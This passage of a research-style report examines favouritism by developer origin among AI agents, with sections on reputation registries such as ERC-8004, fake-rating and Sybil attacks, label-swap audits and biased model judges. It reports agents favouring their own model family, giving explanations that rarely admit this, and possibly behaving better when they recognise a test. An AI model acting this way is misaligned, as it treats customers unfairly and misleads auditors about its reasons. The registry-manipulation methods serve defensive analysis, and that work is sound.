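Favouritism can arise even when everyone agrees on the facts, if developers interpret them differently. Suppose everyone knows that an agent helped a cheat. That agent is still good under simple standing but bad under stern judging. Nakamura and Masuda describe earlier work by Uchida and Sigmund in which this difference alone led followers of stern judging to favour one another.

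Kessinger and colleagues examined what happens when two groups of equal size keep separate records and may use different rules. The table shows how many members of each group had a good reputation in the other group's record.

| Rules in use | Good reputations across groups |
|---|---|
| Both groups use simple standing | 90% |
| Both groups use stern judging | 47% |
| One of each: stern group's members, in the lenient group's record | 83% |
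| One of each: lenient group's members, in the stern group's record | 75% |

In the mixed case, the stern group receives more help than it gives. Suppose two agents, one from each group, each get one chance to help the other, and helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3. Leaving aside accidental failures to help, the stern agent gains 0.83 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.74 points on average, and the lenient agent gains 0.75 × 3 − 0.83 × 1 = 1.42. Agents that can switch groups therefore have a reason to join the stern one. Kessinger and colleagues found that stern judging could spread from a minority and displace simple standing, even though two groups cooperate less when both use stern judging than when both use simple standing.

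Developers that each choose a rule for their own record may therefore drift towards the one that produces the most favouritism. When Nakamura and Masuda let different groups use different rules, stern groups earned more whenever help gave the recipient twice what the helper gave up. But when help gave the recipient six times as much, the advantage went to whichever rule was already common enough. A lenient rule would be safer if developers adopted it together.

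The largest developer may be the hardest to persuade to join a common reputation record. Kessinger and colleagues found that when two groups use the same rule, the larger one usually earns more and grows, because its members agree about reputations with more of the population. A developer with most of the market would lose that advantage by joining.

Simple standing and stern judging both produce 99% cooperation when all agents share one accurate record. Leniency matters when agents see different records, for example because some read an outdated copy or a developer's connection fails. Simple standing, the more lenient rule, limits the harm from such disagreements, while stern judging multiplies it. Developers could also choose a rule between the two. When Nakamura and Masuda had observers use stern judging only some of the time, favouritism rose gradually with the share of stern judgments.

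### One entry per agent or one per developer

A registry could hold an entry for each agent, or a single entry for each developer that summarises how its agents behave. A developer-level entry would be easier to maintain and would cover agents with no history, but it would also give every agent from the same developer the same reputation.

In theory, groups can still cooperate with each other when agents judge outsiders by their group's reputation. Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, modelled agents that judge members of their own group individually but give all members of another group the same reputation. He checked all 65,536 combinations of behaviour and assessment rules. Some led to full cooperation, and others to help for insiders only. When agents used the same rule to assess dealings within and between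 groups, only full cooperation was stable, and only under the rules called simple standing and stern judging. Groups policed their own members' conduct towards outsiders, because bad conduct would damage their shared reputation.

However, all the stable forms of cooperation in Masuda's model require:

b × (share of dealings within the group) > c

An individual can't noticeably change the reputation of a very large group, so it gains from behaving well only in its dealings with insiders. In the lending example, where help is worth three times what the helper gives up, more than a third of all dealings would have to be within the group for good behaviour to be worthwhile. If four developers had equal numbers of agents and the agents met at random, only a quarter of dealings would be within a group. Masuda's model has infinitely many groups, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that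 group reputations work poorly in the open markets where cooperation across developers matters most.

Judging outsiders as a group can also create favouritism without any shared records. In Montrey and Shultz (2019), *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, 1,000 simulated agents repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten neighbours each and learned from experience how likely each neighbour was to cooperate. When agents tracked every neighbour separately, about 84% of their choices were cooperative, whichever group the neighbour belonged to. When agents instead treated all members of the other group as one individual, a single refusal by an outsider made an agent less willing to cooperate with every outsider. The outsiders it turned away retaliated against its whole group, and cooperation between the groups broke down.

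The gap was smaller when there were more groups or when cooperation brought a larger benefit. With only two groups, it remained large even when each agent had just three neighbours. A market with a handful of developers is closer to the two-group case than to one with twenty groups. An AI agent's own memory could produce the same pattern, for instance if the agent saves a note that GPT agents break their promises instead of recording which agent broke which promise.

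Larger groups make the problem worse. Stewart and Raihani (2022), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, modelled agents that decide whether to help a group's members based on how many of them helped in the previous round. When the recipient gained five times what the helper lost, agents were more likely than not to help as long as they dealt with about ten or fewer members of each group. When the recipient gained twenty times as much, the limit was about 50. An agent that judged a popular model family as a single group could easily deal with more than 50 of its members.

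The underlying problem, according to Kawakatsu and colleagues, is that group reputations give an individual little reason to behave well. In their model, an observer judges a whole group by the conduct of one randomly chosen member, so what any other member does has little effect on how others treat that member. Cooperation could withstand agents that helped nobody when agents relied on individual reputations, but not when they relied on group reputations two-thirds of the time, even though everyone saw the same reputations.

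Agents may still turn to group reputations if looking up individuals is expensive. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, when lookups reduced an agent's payoff enough, agents that judged only by group displaced those that checked individuals, and were then displaced by agents that helped nobody. Reliance on group reputations was also hard to reverse. In one setting, where helping reduced the helper's payoff by 1, a population that had come to rely mostly on group reputations went back to individual ones only after the loss from a lookup fell below about 0.35. A registry should therefore be cheap to consult from the start, since lowering the price later might not undo the habit.

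*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about general impressions. In its model, newcomers sometimes judge others by the overall reputation of the established population instead of by individual records. As newcomers did this more often, the number of stable cooperative combinations of rule and behaviour rose from 25 to 60. But the impression came from the population's behaviour, not from a label, and only rare newcomers relied on it. Relying on it also gave cooperators no extra protection against agents that help nobody. The result suggests that a general impression can be a harmless stopgap when most agents use individual records.

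Simulations by De and colleagues, in which agents shifted from judging groups to judging individuals, suggest that individual entries are also more informative in a mixed market. Those agents could rely only on their own past encounters, whereas a registry would also cover agents they had never met.

### What a shared registry would need

To remove favouritism that comes from the records themselves, a registry would need to show every developer's agents the same entry for any given agent, including after a correction. If a developer corrected a mistake only in its own copy, the records would disagree again, which is how the favouritism starts.

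Developers would also need to agree on one assessment rule, preferably a lenient one like simple standing. Under this rule, a lender's agent would lose standing for refusing a reliable borrower without good reason, but not for giving an unreliable one another chance.

Finally, the entries should describe individual agents and be easy to look up. They needn't mention the developer, so the registry is compatible with hiding origin. Leaving the developer out may even help, since one mid-sized model in Chen's experiments relied less on individual records when it could see a group label. An entry is useful only if it stays attached to the same agent, which is hard to ensure when an operator can copy or rename its agents.

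## Can a shared reputation registry work for agents that can be copied and renamed?

A shared registry can work for agents that can be copied and renamed if their operators lose more from a bad record than they gain by cheating. The main deployed example, a standard called ERC-8004, doesn't ensure this. It runs on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, and anyone can use it to register an agent or rate someone else's.

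### How ERC-8004 works

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Hiring an agent through it works like this:

1. An operator registers the agent in the identity registry and receives a numbered token. The token links to a file that gives the agent's name, what it does and how to reach it.
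2. A customer, or the customer's own agent, finds it there, looks up its ratings and hires it.
3. The customer posts a rating to the reputation registry. The rating is a number, with optional tags for what the number measures and an optional link to evidence such as proof of payment.
4. For riskier work, the operator can use the validation registry to ask an independent party to check the result, for instance by running the job again.

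The rules on who may post a rating have loosened. In the first draft, customers had to register, and the agent they hired had to authorise their feedback. A later draft from Ethereum let unregistered customers post ratings but still required the agent's authorisation, and warned that fake identities could still inflate scores. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the deployed version, any account can rate an agent, except those of its registered owner or operator. An owner can get around this restriction by opening a second account.

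The registry has no official score. Readers choose which raters and which tag to include, and the registry returns the average. If Claude agents counted only ratings from other Claude agents, and GPT agents did the same, they would in effect be keeping separate records again. Each blockchain already has its own copy of the registries, and Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different chains.

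### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Nobody had yet deployed the validation registry on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
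| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as likely fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never had a registration file. The count of live services uses a loose standard, since it includes any agent whose valid file declares a service.

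A single fake rating can do a lot of damage because the registry uses a plain average and accepts almost any number. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target score t, an attacker posts:

fake rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this but wouldn't stop an attacker from posting many ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about 3 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach that average.

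In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to inflate a reputation or outvote others. To find likely cases, the researchers traced where each rater's account got its first money and flagged accounts with a common source. A common source isn't proof, because a company that funds accounts for many real customers would create the same pattern. But the largest flagged groups also worked through long lists of agents, repeatedly giving the same scores and tags, which looks automated. Where an agent also had other ratings, those from flagged accounts raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. One developer's supporters could use the same method to lower the scores of a rival's agents.

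Xiong and colleagues recommend six repairs:

- Hide agents without a working registration file from searches, and give them no reputation.
- Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and define one standard overall rating.
- Replace the average with a median or similar measure, and limit how much each rater counts. One rater on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require each rating to refer to a real payment or task.
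- Make influence expensive, for example by requiring a deposit that the rater loses if the rating turns out to be false.
- Treat raters that share a source of money or a verified identity as one rater.

The researchers haven't tested these repairs, and some would work only if combined with others. For example, a median withstands a few extreme ratings but fails when fake accounts supply more than half of all ratings, as the flagged accounts did on two of the three chains.

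Newer figures cover less than the earlier study. OB-David's forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* counted about 34,000 agents on Ethereum by 9 June 2026. Around 95% had no ratings, and agents rarely rated one another. OB-David asks readers to check the method, but the results are consistent with the earlier study. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agents had registered across blockchain markets by October. That is about three times the May total for the three chains, but it doesn't show how many of the agents do any work.

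### When cheating and starting again pays

Even if every rating were honest, an operator could cheat its customers and then register its agent under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when this is profitable. In the model, better ratings and a longer record bring an agent more business. In each period, the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or steal part of the money they entrust to it and start again with a poor or empty record. The money goes to whoever controls the agent, so the choice is in effect the operator's.

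The condition for honesty is simplest when reputations change very slowly and the agent has paid no deposit. Let v be the agent's business per period, f the fee it earns on each dollar of business, s the share it can steal, and k the cost of starting again. Income one period later is worth β times as much as income now, where β is below 1. Honesty pays if:

f × v ÷ (1 − β) ≥ s × v − k + R

The left side is the value of all the agent's honest fees, now and in future. On the right, R is the value today of what it earns after starting again. If a newcomer gets business of v₀ per period, R is the larger of two amounts:

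- β × f × v₀ ÷ (1 − β), if the agent is honest from then on
- β × (s × v₀ − k) ÷ (1 − β), if it steals and starts again every period

Suppose an established agent handles $1,000 of business per period, earns a 6% fee and could steal 70%. The first two rows use the paper's baseline values, scaled to dollars. The third assumes that starting again is easier.

| β | Newcomer's business per period | Cost of starting again | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
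|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $10 | $50 | $600 | $655 |
| 0.95 | $10 | $50 | $1,200 | $661 |
| 0.95 | $50 | $1 | $1,200 | $1,345 |

In the first row, the operator does better by cheating because it puts too little weight on future fees. In the second, it gives those fees more weight and stays honest. In the third, it gives them the same weight as in the second, but a new identity costs so little, and newcomers get so much business, that it does better by stealing every period.

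The third row shows a conflict between welcoming newcomers and deterring cheats. Honest newcomers need customers who are willing to try them, but the more willing customers are, the more a cheat gains by starting again. Raising the cost of starting again from $1 to just over $8 would make honesty more profitable than cheating in this example. But an honest newcomer earns only $3 per period at first, so it would need nearly three periods to cover that cost.

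A good record can also make cheating more tempting, since it brings in more money to steal. With the first row's values, an agent does better by cheating than by staying honest once it handles more than about $446 per period. A lender's agent therefore can't assume that a long, clean record will continue as the sums grow.

Deposits can help. Suppose the agent in the first row must deposit $100, which it forfeits if it cheats, and tying up that money costs it $3 per period. Honesty is then worth $570 and cheating $555. But Gatta and colleagues found that larger deposits reduce the effort honest agents put into quality, because each dollar of business earns them less.

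### What should a record attach to?

An operator can also escape a bad record, or exploit a good one, without cheating anyone first. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe three ways. The operator can change an agent's model, instructions or tools while keeping its name, so the old ratings no longer describe the agent. It can drop a name with a bad record and start a new one. Or someone can copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and run it under another name, relying on its resemblance to the original.

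A lender that loses customers because its agent has a poor record has a reason to fix or replace the agent, whether or not the agent cares. Hu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that reputation can't govern language-model agents. They argue partly that a bad rating doesn't hurt an agent as it would hurt a person, but they also accept that expensive identities could make fake ones unprofitable. Their criticism is strongest against registries that record only a name, because the operator behind the name may lose nothing.

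A registry could attach its records to the model version, the deployment (one agent with its particular model, instructions and tools) or the operator.

| Record attaches to | Newcomers | Agents of a disliked developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A new agent on a known model has a record at once, but a new developer's model has none | All share one score, including any unfair ratings |
| Deployment | Every new agent starts with no record | Each can earn its own score, but must start again after every major change |
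| Operator | A known operator's new agent has a record at once, but a new operator has none | Each is judged by its operator's record, whichever model it uses |

A record for each model version would give the same score to agents that behave differently, as the developer-level entries in the previous section do. It would also reveal the agent's origin to everyone who reads it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a few scores would cover much of the market.

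A record for each deployment describes behaviour best, provided the registry detects changes, which ERC-8004 doesn't. In its public discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't cover its language model, and a different model can make the agent behave very differently. Later in the thread, Merlini Ferrão (2026) proposed publishing a hash, a short code computed from a description of the agent that includes its model and provider. If the operator swaps the model and updates the description, the hash changes and readers can see that something is different.

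Such a code could reveal the agent's origin. There are only a few popular models, so anyone who knew the rest of the description could try each model's name until the code matched. Adding a secret random value before computing the code would prevent this. The code also doesn't prove which model is running, because an operator could publish one description and run something else. Similarly, Merlini Ferrão acknowledges that an agent can log the right codes while taking other actions it doesn't log.

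Starting a new record after every change could also encourage favouritism, because a lender's agent that finds an empty record may fall back on whatever else it knows, including the developer's name. Agents whose developers frequently release new models would be more exposed to this, because their records would be empty more of the time.

A record for each operator stays in place through model updates and name changes, and it means that bad conduct harms the reputation of the party that can prevent it. It also lets an operator change developers without losing its history. But if the registry kept only operator records, they could hide a sudden drop in quality after an update, and one faulty agent could damage the reputation of an operator's other agents.

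The best arrangement is probably a lasting record for each operator, with a separate entry for each deployment. After a major change to a deployment, its entry would show the date of the change and start new ratings, while the operator's record continued. The entry wouldn't need to name the model. New operators would still have no record, so they would need small jobs or deposits to build one.

### When honest raters favour their own kind

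None of the six repairs deals with real customers whose agents rate their own kind more generously. Suppose 60% of raters run on developer X's models and 40% on developer Y's. Every agent deserves 7 out of 10, but every rater adds half a point for agents of its own origin. If raters meet agents at random, the average ratings are:

X's agents: 7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 7.3

Y's agents: 7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 7.2

X's agents gain 0.3 points and Y's gain 0.2, so X's agents score 0.1 higher for the same work. This advantage grows with the imbalance between the raters: if X's share were 90%, its agents would gain 0.45 points and Y's only 0.05. A shared registry would then show everyone the same biased scores, and even an agent with no bias of its own would treat Y's agents worse.

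The registry can't correct this from the averages alone. Scores of 7.3 and 7.2 could come from biased raters and equally good agents, or from fair raters and slightly better agents on X's side. It can tell these apart only if it knows which raters are which:

| | Average from X's raters | Average from Y's raters | Simple average | Both groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's agents | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.25 |
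| Y's agents | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.25 |

Giving the two groups of raters equal weight removes the gap. To do this, the registry needs to know each rater's origin, but not the origin of the agents they rate, and it doesn't have to disclose either. It could instead infer the groups by checking which raters tend to agree, but this would be a less reliable estimate of the same information. Equal weighting also assumes that both groups are equally biased. If only X's raters added the half point, X's agents would still be 0.25 points ahead.

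If 95% of raters ran on X's models and 5% on Y's, weighting the two groups equally would make each of Y's raters count 19 times as much as each of X's. An attacker would then gain a lot by labelling fake raters as Y's, so the registry would have to verify raters' origins instead of relying on self-reports.

### What the defences cost

One way to make fake reputations expensive is to replace ratings with records of real payments. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million, that agents and other software made through the x402 payment system between March and August 2026.

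Suppose your agent regularly pays a translation service, and another buyer pays both that service and a data provider your agent has never used. Anduin treats this as evidence in favour of the data provider, and larger payments along this path count as stronger evidence. An attacker can invent a thousand buyers that pay its own fake provider, but they count only if they also pay your translation service, which is money the attacker doesn't get back. The fake provider's score can never exceed what the attacker has paid to services your agent already uses, as long as the attacker owns none of those services.

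The researchers tested this on 813 buyers who had spent $41,331 between them. The table compares the best version of Anduin with a standard method that counts how many similar buyers use a provider.

| | Counting similar buyers | Anduin |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked provider was the buyer's actual next choice | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| Cost of putting a fake provider first for all 813 buyers | $358 (0.9% of their spending) | $8,259 (20%) |
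| Cost of getting it into all their top 25s | $50 | $554 |

Anduin made the most ambitious attack 23 times as expensive and was almost as accurate. But narrower attacks remain cheap. It would cost an attacker $291 to reach first place for only the biggest buyer, which had spent $12,612.

Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer with no payment history, and it can't rate a new provider until a connected buyer has paid that provider. It also measures what buyers chose, which isn't always what served them well. If GPT agents mostly buy from other GPT agents, the paths through their payments will mostly lead to GPT agents, and Anduin could reinforce the favouritism. Each buyer gets its own ranking, so there is no shared rating of a provider. Ramji and colleagues didn't test for effects of origin.

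AgentValve, a system proposed by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much a buyer can lose instead of trying to improve reputation scores. Agents set limits on how far they trust one another, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust between buyer and seller has enough unused trust to cover it. If honest agents together extend $20 of trust to an attacker's agents, the attacker can put at most $20 of their money at risk at any time, however many identities it creates. Approving a common payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a loan but not for a typical x402 payment of 1 cent. New sellers must also pay a fee to join through an agent the system already trusts.

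The most direct defence against fresh starts is to tie each agent to a verified operator. A registry could then count all of an operator's accounts as one rater and keep the operator's record when it renames an agent. However, someone would have to check identities, and the checks would be hardest on small operators and those with good reasons to stay anonymous. The checks also would not show whether an operator's agents do good work.

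Verifying operators would not solve the problem of biased raters either. A registry may record that a bank controls a rater but not which developer's model the rater runs on. To correct for favouritism, the registry would need reliable evidence of which model the rater uses, from the developer or the company that hosts the model.

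## Who could enforce equal treatment, and how would they detect a breach?

One refusal seldom proves favouritism, because a lender's agent can nearly always give a sound reason for turning down a customer. An auditor needs to compare many similar decisions and control the origin label the agent sees. Large biases can be detected in relatively few trials, but small ones take thousands. Enforcement is harder because the organisations with the best access to agents often have a commercial interest in the result.

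### Testing with swapped labels

Fair-housing groups use paired testing to look for discrimination. They send two people, one white and one black, with matching incomes and references to the same landlord and compare the offers. Researchers have tested lenders in the same way.

A label-swap test applies this method to agents: the auditor sends each request twice, in separate sessions, with only the origin label changed. Two human testers always differ a little in manner, whereas two copies of a request can match word for word. But an agent's decisions vary from one session to the next, so the auditor needs enough trials to rule out chance. If the agent approves a share p₁ of requests under one label and p₂ under the other, and p̄ is the average of the two, then:

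trials per label = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests on a fair agent. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

| Approval rates under the two labels | Trials needed per label |
|---|---|
| 51% and 15% (Claude's two mislabelled partners in the purchasing experiment) | 26 |
| 70% and 50% (the lender in the first section) | 93 |
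| 50% and 40% | about 390 |
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. The formula assumes that every trial is independent, but sending the same request under both labels can reduce the number. Suppose the label changes the decision on 15% of requests, hurting the outsider on 10% and helping it on 5%. The gap is still 5 points, but detecting it would take about 470 pairs, or 940 trials, instead of roughly 3,120.

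A 5% false-alarm rate also means that a fair agent tested on 20 tasks will fail one of them on average. In the monitoring experiment, an apparent gap shrank to almost nothing in a larger rerun. An auditor should therefore repeat a failed test on fresh requests before penalising anyone.

The test detects only favouritism that responds to what the auditor varies, so it misses favouritism that depends on writing style or on separate reputation records. It also requires false labels, so if a platform verifies every agent's origin, the auditor will need the platform to issue test identities. The requests should look like ordinary business, in case an agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

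### What explanations and activity logs miss

An agent's explanations are poor evidence, although reading them would be easier. When Cassel and colleagues paired Claude with another Claude, it acknowledged the influence of identity in only about one transcript in ten. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a study of pairs of agents making risky decisions, found that agents' accounts of who was responsible bore little relation to how they had compromised, and warns against relying on such reports for oversight.

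Favouritism can also go unrecorded in activity logs. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, put 20 agents into two groups with invented names, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, an agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions, such as complimenting it, cooperating, staying neutral or criticising it. Each action raised or lowered a trust score between 0 and 1. Lee ran the experiment on six open models, 20 times in each condition.

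Agents trusted both groups equally when the group names were hidden. When the names were visible, all six models treated their own group better, and the gap in trust ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3. Yet no model criticised or gossiped more, and no action's share of Llama's total changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. Instead, the models directed more of their friendly actions to their own group. Qwen3 complimented members of its own group 15 percentage points more often than outsiders and cooperated with them 16 points more often, while it chose the neutral action 30 points more often with outsiders.

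A lender's overall approval rate could hide favouritism by developer origin. If its agent receives 100 requests from Claude agents and 100 from GPT agents, the log shows a 60% approval rate whether it approves 60 from each group or 70 from Claude agents and 50 from GPT agents. An auditor can tell the two cases apart only if the log also records each applicant's origin, which the lender's agent itself needn't see.

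Lee's models were small. Agents also saw their own trust scores and acted on them, so the size of the trust gaps depends on the simulation's rules, though the finding about logs doesn't. Searching the agents' reasoning for group names wouldn't have helped much either, since the names appeared in only 7% to 31% of the reasons agents gave when labels were visible.

### When the judge is also a model

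An auditor can count loan approvals, but deciding whether an agent negotiated in good faith or gave an adequate reason for a refusal takes judgement. With thousands of transcripts to review, the judge will probably be another model, which may itself be biased. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognise and favour their own writing. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025 that model judges favoured answers from their own model families, even after adjusting for the quality of the answers.

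Differences in answer quality make this bias difficult to measure. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare pairs of answers from those families, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting each tie as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other three judges | Difference |
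|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% | 8 points |
| Yi | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Llama | 54% | 51% | 3 points |

All four judges favoured their own family. Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family separates this bias from differences in answer quality. The more obvious measure, how much each judge preferred its own family to the others, would have been misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, regardless of the judge. By that measure, Qwen's judge would have looked heavily biased, by 16 points, and Yi's not at all.

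Hiding names worked well in the voting games described earlier, but it does little when models judge written answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked eight recent models to answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names on 200 of the questions reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions. The judges seem to respond to the text rather than the label. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict their own family's wording much better than other families', and that adjusting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

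*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in models that judge answers about images, though GPT-4o showed little. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test graded by three leading models, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards their own model families. Grading for specific failures may limit the influence of a judge's taste, but Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with yes-or-no checklists.

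Mixed panels help if their membership is balanced. In a dispute between a Gemma agent and a Llama agent, a panel with one judge from each family would still lean towards Gemma, because Gemma's judge is more biased. Excluding both families avoids this but makes the panel smaller. Awuni and colleagues found that removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes, and that reversing the order of two answers changed the winner 55% of the time. A panel should therefore see every pair in both orders. Where an auditor can count approvals or money, it's better not to use a judge.

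### Public institutions in reputation theory

If an auditor finds a breach, one way to punish the offending agent is to give it a bad reputation, so that others refuse to deal with it. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models a board of observers that assigns reputations by watching how individuals treat one another and announcing who is good and who is bad.

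The board needs a rule for combining its members' opinions. A strict board clears an agent only if every member judges it honest, while a tolerant board clears it if at least one does. Suppose each member clears an honest agent 95% of the time and a cheat 20% of the time. With two members judging independently, a strict board clears 90% of honest agents and 4% of cheats, while a tolerant board clears 99.8% of honest agents and 36% of cheats.

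Following the board is voluntary, and whether agents that rely on it do better than agents that trust their own judgement depends on the assessment rule. Under stern judging, which condemns anyone who helps a bad agent, reliance on a strict board could spread from a single follower in the model, but reliance on a tolerant board usually couldn't. The first follower of a tolerant board sees nearly everyone as good, so it helps many agents that don't help it, and about half the others condemn it anyway. Under simple standing, the more lenient rule, reliance on a large board spread at all but the strictest thresholds. Once everyone follows a strict board, an agent gains nothing by leaving under either rule, because it loses its own good reputation when it refuses partners whom the others consider good. Adoption is therefore hardest at the start, and developers would run less risk by joining at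 the same time.

The board also needs money. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, calculate the most that members would pay under stern judging, assuming that cooperation collapses without the board. With one observer who errs 1% of the time, and help that costs 1 and is worth 3, it is:

(3 − 1) × 0.99 = 1.98 per round

Developers that already keep their own records have less to gain from a common body. In the four-developer example in the section on separate records, agents cooperated 62% of the time under stern judging and 96% under simple standing. Raising cooperation to 99% is worth about 0.7 per round under stern judging and 0.06 under simple standing. Developers with lenient rules would so have little reason to pay for a common body, even though the remaining harm falls mostly on outsiders.

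Some members might also stop paying, so the board can audit members and give evaders a bad reputation. Kessinger and Plotkin prove that evaders who otherwise behave well can't spread if the chance of catching them in each round exceeds the fee as a share of the maximum. A fee of 10% of the maximum therefore requires a detection rate above 10%.

Bribery is a greater threat, since a good reputation is valuable and a board member can sell one. Radzvilavicius and colleagues offer what they call a rudimentary condition for honesty. If N individuals each pay T to a board of Q members, and a member who takes a bribe B is caught with probability p and loses its income, the member stays honest when:

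(1 − p) × B < N × T ÷ Q

With 1,000 agents (N) paying 0.1 each (T), each member of a five-person board (Q) earns 20. At a 20% chance of discovery (p), members would refuse a bribe (B) below 25. That limit looks too high, because it assumes a member must choose between the bribe and the salary. A member who isn't caught keeps both. If one who is caught loses both, the condition for refusing becomes (1 − p) × B < p × N × T ÷ Q, and the limit falls to 5. It would rise again if a member who was caught also lost future salary. A developer could afford far larger bribes than a single agent, since one favourable ruling might benefit millions of its agents. Kessinger and Plotkin's remedy is to audit the board members too.

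### Contracts and mediators

Reputation is only one way to give agents an incentive to behave well. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several, using six language models and four games in which each player gains by letting others down. They told every model to maximise its own points.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. The players could sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. A lone defector then keeps only 1 and its partner gets 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Alternatively, each player could choose whether to let a mediator decide for it. The mediator announces in advance that if both players hand over their decisions, it will cooperate for both, and if only one does, it will defect for that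 player. When one player has handed over its decision, the other gets 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by keeping its own.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, including past partners' histories | 23% |
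| Reputation, showing only the partner's own history | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In a simulation where users moved to whichever models earned more, the last three arrangements reached 99% or more. Reputation did poorly partly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Giving them more detail made things worse. A registry for AI agents should therefore probably give them a simple verdict and leave the long history to auditors.

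The games tested cooperation in general, not favouritism by origin. The software also carried out every contract automatically, whereas a real contract for equal treatment would need someone to detect breaches and hold the money. For example, an operator could put down a deposit that it loses if its agent fails a label-swap test.

Suppose favouritism earns an operator $10,000 a year, and an auditor tests a quarter of operators each year with an 80% chance of catching a biased agent. The yearly chance of being caught is 20%, so the deposit must exceed $50,000 to deter favouritism. A fair operator would have a 1.25% chance each year of losing it by mistake, an average loss of $625 a year. If the auditor takes the deposit only after two failed tests, the yearly chance of catching a biased agent falls to 16% and the deposit must rise to $62,500. Retesting is well worth this slightly weaker deterrence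 because it cuts the fair operator's average loss to about $39 a year.

### Which organisation could do it?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by how much governance the agents share. A company that runs every agent in a system can control all of them. On a platform shared by several companies, control depends on agreed rules, and on the open internet there is no central authority. A platform operator could therefore enforce equal treatment in its own marketplace, but no one could enforce it everywhere.

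| | Likely funding | Access | Powers | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Members' fees | Agents that members submit | Withhold a certificate, expel a member | The largest developers pay most and may shape the rules |
| Platform operator | Charges on transactions | All agents on the platform, and the labels they see | Suspend an agent or rank it lower | It may sell agents or models of its own |
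| Regulator | Public money | Whatever the law lets it demand | Fines and binding orders | Political pressure and lobbying |
| Independent auditor | Usually the firm it audits | Whatever its contract allows | Publish its findings | It wants the firm's business again next year |

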